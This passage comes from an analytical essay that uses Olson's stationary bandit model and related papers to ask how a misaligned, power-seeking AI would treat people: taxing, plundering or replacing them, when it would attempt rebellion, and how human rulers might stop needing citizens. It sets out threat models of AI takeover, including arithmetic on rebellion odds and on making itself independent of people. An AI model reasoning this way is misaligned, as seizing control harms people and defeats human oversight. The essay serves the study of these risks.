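| 0.6 | 50 | 80 | −350 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | −100 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 80 | 1,400 |

The AI with a discount factor of 0.6 plunders, the one at 0.8 taxes, and the one at 0.95 replaces people. Patience therefore keeps an AI from plundering people but leads it to replace them once it can do without them. If so, a perfectly patient AI could bring about the worst outcome even without Thompson's three conditions. The VOC, which planned to sell nutmeg for many years, made a similar choice when it replaced the people of Banda.

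The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the machines would yield less than 20 tons a period, the AI would never replace people, however patient it was. But the cost of replacing people would probably fall as robots improved. The AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would choose replacement once *C* fell below 300 tons. It might tax people until it could pay for the robots that would replace them.

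The AI has to choose between governing people and replacing them only if its machines need something that people are using. If it could build the machines in deserts or in space, it could run them and tax people as well. So the threat of replacement depends on how much the AI would gain by taking people's farms, cities and power supplies after it had used whatever else was available.

### The dispute over comparative advantage

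Thompson gives a reason why people's work would keep its value. Even an AI that was better than people at everything would have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that it would give up less by doing those than by doing others. It could leave the rest to people.

Suppose a machine can either refine 10 tons of zinc a day or do engineering worth 50 tons of zinc. A person can refine one ton a day and is useless at engineering. For every ton of zinc the machine refines, the AI gives up engineering worth 5 tons, so it does better to keep the machine on engineering and get its zinc from people. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would have much more valuable uses for its computing power than routine production, so people would be worth taxing.

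Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, replies that this arithmetic assumes people will continue to exist. In the example, a person refines a ton of zinc a day. If the land and energy that keep that person alive could instead run equipment producing 5 tons a day, the AI loses 4 tons a day by keeping the person, even if it takes everything they make. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after people began to drive cars, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

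Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. An AI collecting all the rest of the Sun's light would still gain a little by taking the roughly one part in two billion that reaches Earth. It would need some reason to leave that light, and the smallness of the sacrifice is not a reason if the AI doesn't care about anyone on Earth. He therefore disagrees with optimists who think the solar system is so large that an AI would leave Earth alone.

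A related argument applies to ordinary labour markets. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, not how much each person will receive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that an AI able to do every job could push wages below what a person needs to live. *AGI will not make labor worthless* responds that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialize and become more productive as AIs multiply. But its argument also depends on people controlling the wealth that automation creates, and a misaligned AI might take that control away.

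*Comparative advantage* also assumes that the parties cannot rob each other. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI will trade with people who already have some protection against it, but the gains from trade do not protect people who have none. A longer future makes an AI willing to rebel at worse odds. In the replacement example, suppose that an attempt uses up 500 tons whether or not it works, and that the AI loses everything if it fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 47 percent. At 0.99, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

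Another way out, from Thompson's conclusion, is for people to pay an AI to limit the damage it does to them. In the example, they would have to pay the patient AI 70 tons a period instead of 20 to make it indifferent between taxing and replacing them. This might work if they were productive enough and the AI had been taking less than they could give. Otherwise they would have to outbid machines that used the same land more productively.

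### How long an AI would need people

The two sides disagree mainly about whether machines could do everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows why this matters with a model in which production needs equipment to do physical work and thinking to direct it. If computers can do every kind of thinking, human thought adds to theirs. People cannot multiply nearly as fast as computers, so their share of all thinking shrinks towards zero.

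Suppose people and computers start out contributing equally, and computing power doubles every three years, which is within the range that Growiec and Prettner expect. If people's contribution stays the same, it will make up about 0.1% of the total after thirty years. If some essential tasks need a human mind, however, human work limits how much the economy can produce, and an AI that wanted more output would have a strong reason to keep people healthy and educated.

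In one of their scenarios, an AI with no interest in human consumption takes control and diverts energy and materials to its own goal, and people die immediately. This follows quite directly from their assumptions, since the AI no longer needs anyone to work for it. The scenario leaves out a period in which an AI has seized power but still relies on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories.

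Thompson's argument is most convincing for the period when an AI still depends on people. An AI that killed the engineers who kept its computers running would lose the computing power it needs, just as a bandit who killed farmers before the harvest would lose the crop. But unlike the bandit, the AI would have good reason to use that time to make itself independent. Its dependence could protect people for years, and perhaps give them a chance to regain control, but it would not give them lasting security.

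### Other reasons an AI might hold back

The economist Joshua Gans argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that an AI might limit its own growth because it could not trust its helpers. As Thompson summarizes it, an AI that wanted to make paperclips might have to create other AIs to acquire resources for it. If it couldn't control them, it might choose not to try to seize everything. Olson's rulers had a similar problem with generals and tax collectors. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control any AI it creates. Gans's argument may be more relevant to earlier, weaker systems, which could understand the danger of building a successor without knowing how to avoid it.

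Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, instead compares an AI's relations with people to relations between species. People cooperate with bees, usually avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton, though they could do great harm to all three. Since greater ability would give an AI new ways to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to destroy them, he sees no reason to think that ability alone makes catastrophe more likely. He admits that indifference can be deadly, since people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning to.

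His examples fit the replacement argument better than they fit his conclusion. Farmers value bees because they have no equally cheap way to pollinate their crops. Swimmers can easily avoid jellyfish, and people rarely want the space that plankton occupy. The rainforest is a better example of what happens when one species wants another's land. Most pairs of species don't compete for land like this, so we can learn little about an AI that wants the resources people live on by counting how many species coexist.

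In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even an AI with no hostility would use the energy stored in living things. He roughly estimates, from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy of collecting a day's sunlight there. If that is right, the biosphere's stored energy equals only about ten days of sunlight, and an AI that planned for centuries would care far more about the land and the light.

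### Where the comparison with a bandit holds and fails

| | Human ruler | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for subjects | He cannot farm a whole district himself | It needs people only until machines can maintain and build other machines |
| Succession | He dies, and rivals may fight over the throne | It can survive in copies, but a newer AI may replace it or its own goals may change |
| Agents | Commanders and officials keep some of the revenue and may disobey | It could use copies of itself, if they kept the same goals |
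| Exit | Subjects may reach the hills or another lord | They need a rival AI that is willing to protect them |
| Outside recognition | Other governments control loans, reserves and legal sales | It needs banks, suppliers and legal owners until it can take or make what they provide |

The comparison works best while an AI is weak enough to need people's cooperation. It would have to get chips from a factory it did not control and buy electricity through somebody's bank account, so companies and governments could withhold things it could not easily take. This is close to Thompson's first case. People would also have a good chance of shutting the AI down at that stage, if they noticed what it was doing.

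The stationary bandit argument becomes less reassuring as the AI grows stronger. Mongol and Manchu rulers had to share their conquests with their armies, and even a cruel king depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. An AI whose agents were reliable copies of itself would face fewer mutinies. That would stop its agents from plundering against its wishes, but it would also remove one of the limits on what it could do to its subjects.

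People could also lose the option of leaving one AI's rule for another's. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI eventually to dominate the others, because a small lead would grow as each AI improved itself. This is less certain than they suggest, since rivals could copy each other's advances or join forces against the leader. Growiec and Prettner also think that people would fare badly even if several AIs stayed in balance.

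### Human rulers who no longer need taxpayers or soldiers

AI could weaken rulers' reasons to look after people even if it never took control. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the power of those in charge. If AI did the work and supplied most of the income, people would no longer bring in much money. Governments could then resemble rentier states.

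Olson's reciprocal rule shows how this would affect a government that cared only about revenue. If it collects 30 percent of national income in tax, and a dollar spent on schools eventually raises income by $4, it gets back $1.20, so it builds the schools. If AI did most of the work and the same dollar raised income by only $1, the government would get back 30 cents and would do better to spend the money on power stations for data centres.

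*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to soldiers and officials. States have needed people to fight, administer the law and pay taxes without constant force. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and citizens can strike or revolt. Competition between countries would push governments to adopt automated weapons and surveillance, which would weaken these checks. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

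In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. This resembles the replacement example, except that people lose their land through prices and laws instead of force.

Governments are still a long way from this position. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's usual share of US output at about 60 percent. The share is roughly half if it includes only employees' pay and benefits, not self-employed earnings. On either measure, the government of the United States, where the largest AI companies operate, would lose a great deal if workers stopped earning.

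People could also prosper without wages. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company works on automating jobs, expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off. They point out that people have other income, such as from investments. Pensioners already live partly on savings and public money, and democratic governments look after them because they vote.

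Oil states show that either outcome is possible. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Autocracies vary too. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Over the same period, infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand.

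Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. Norway is a more encouraging example because its voters already controlled the government when the oil money arrived. It suggests people would have a better chance of sharing in AI's income if they secured their claim to it while governments still needed their work.

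Public payments would not fully solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone else would gain power over the citizens who had once supported it. Giving people shares in the companies might make their income harder to cut off. But shares have value only if courts and police uphold their owners' rights, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or service would have less to lose by taking the shares away.
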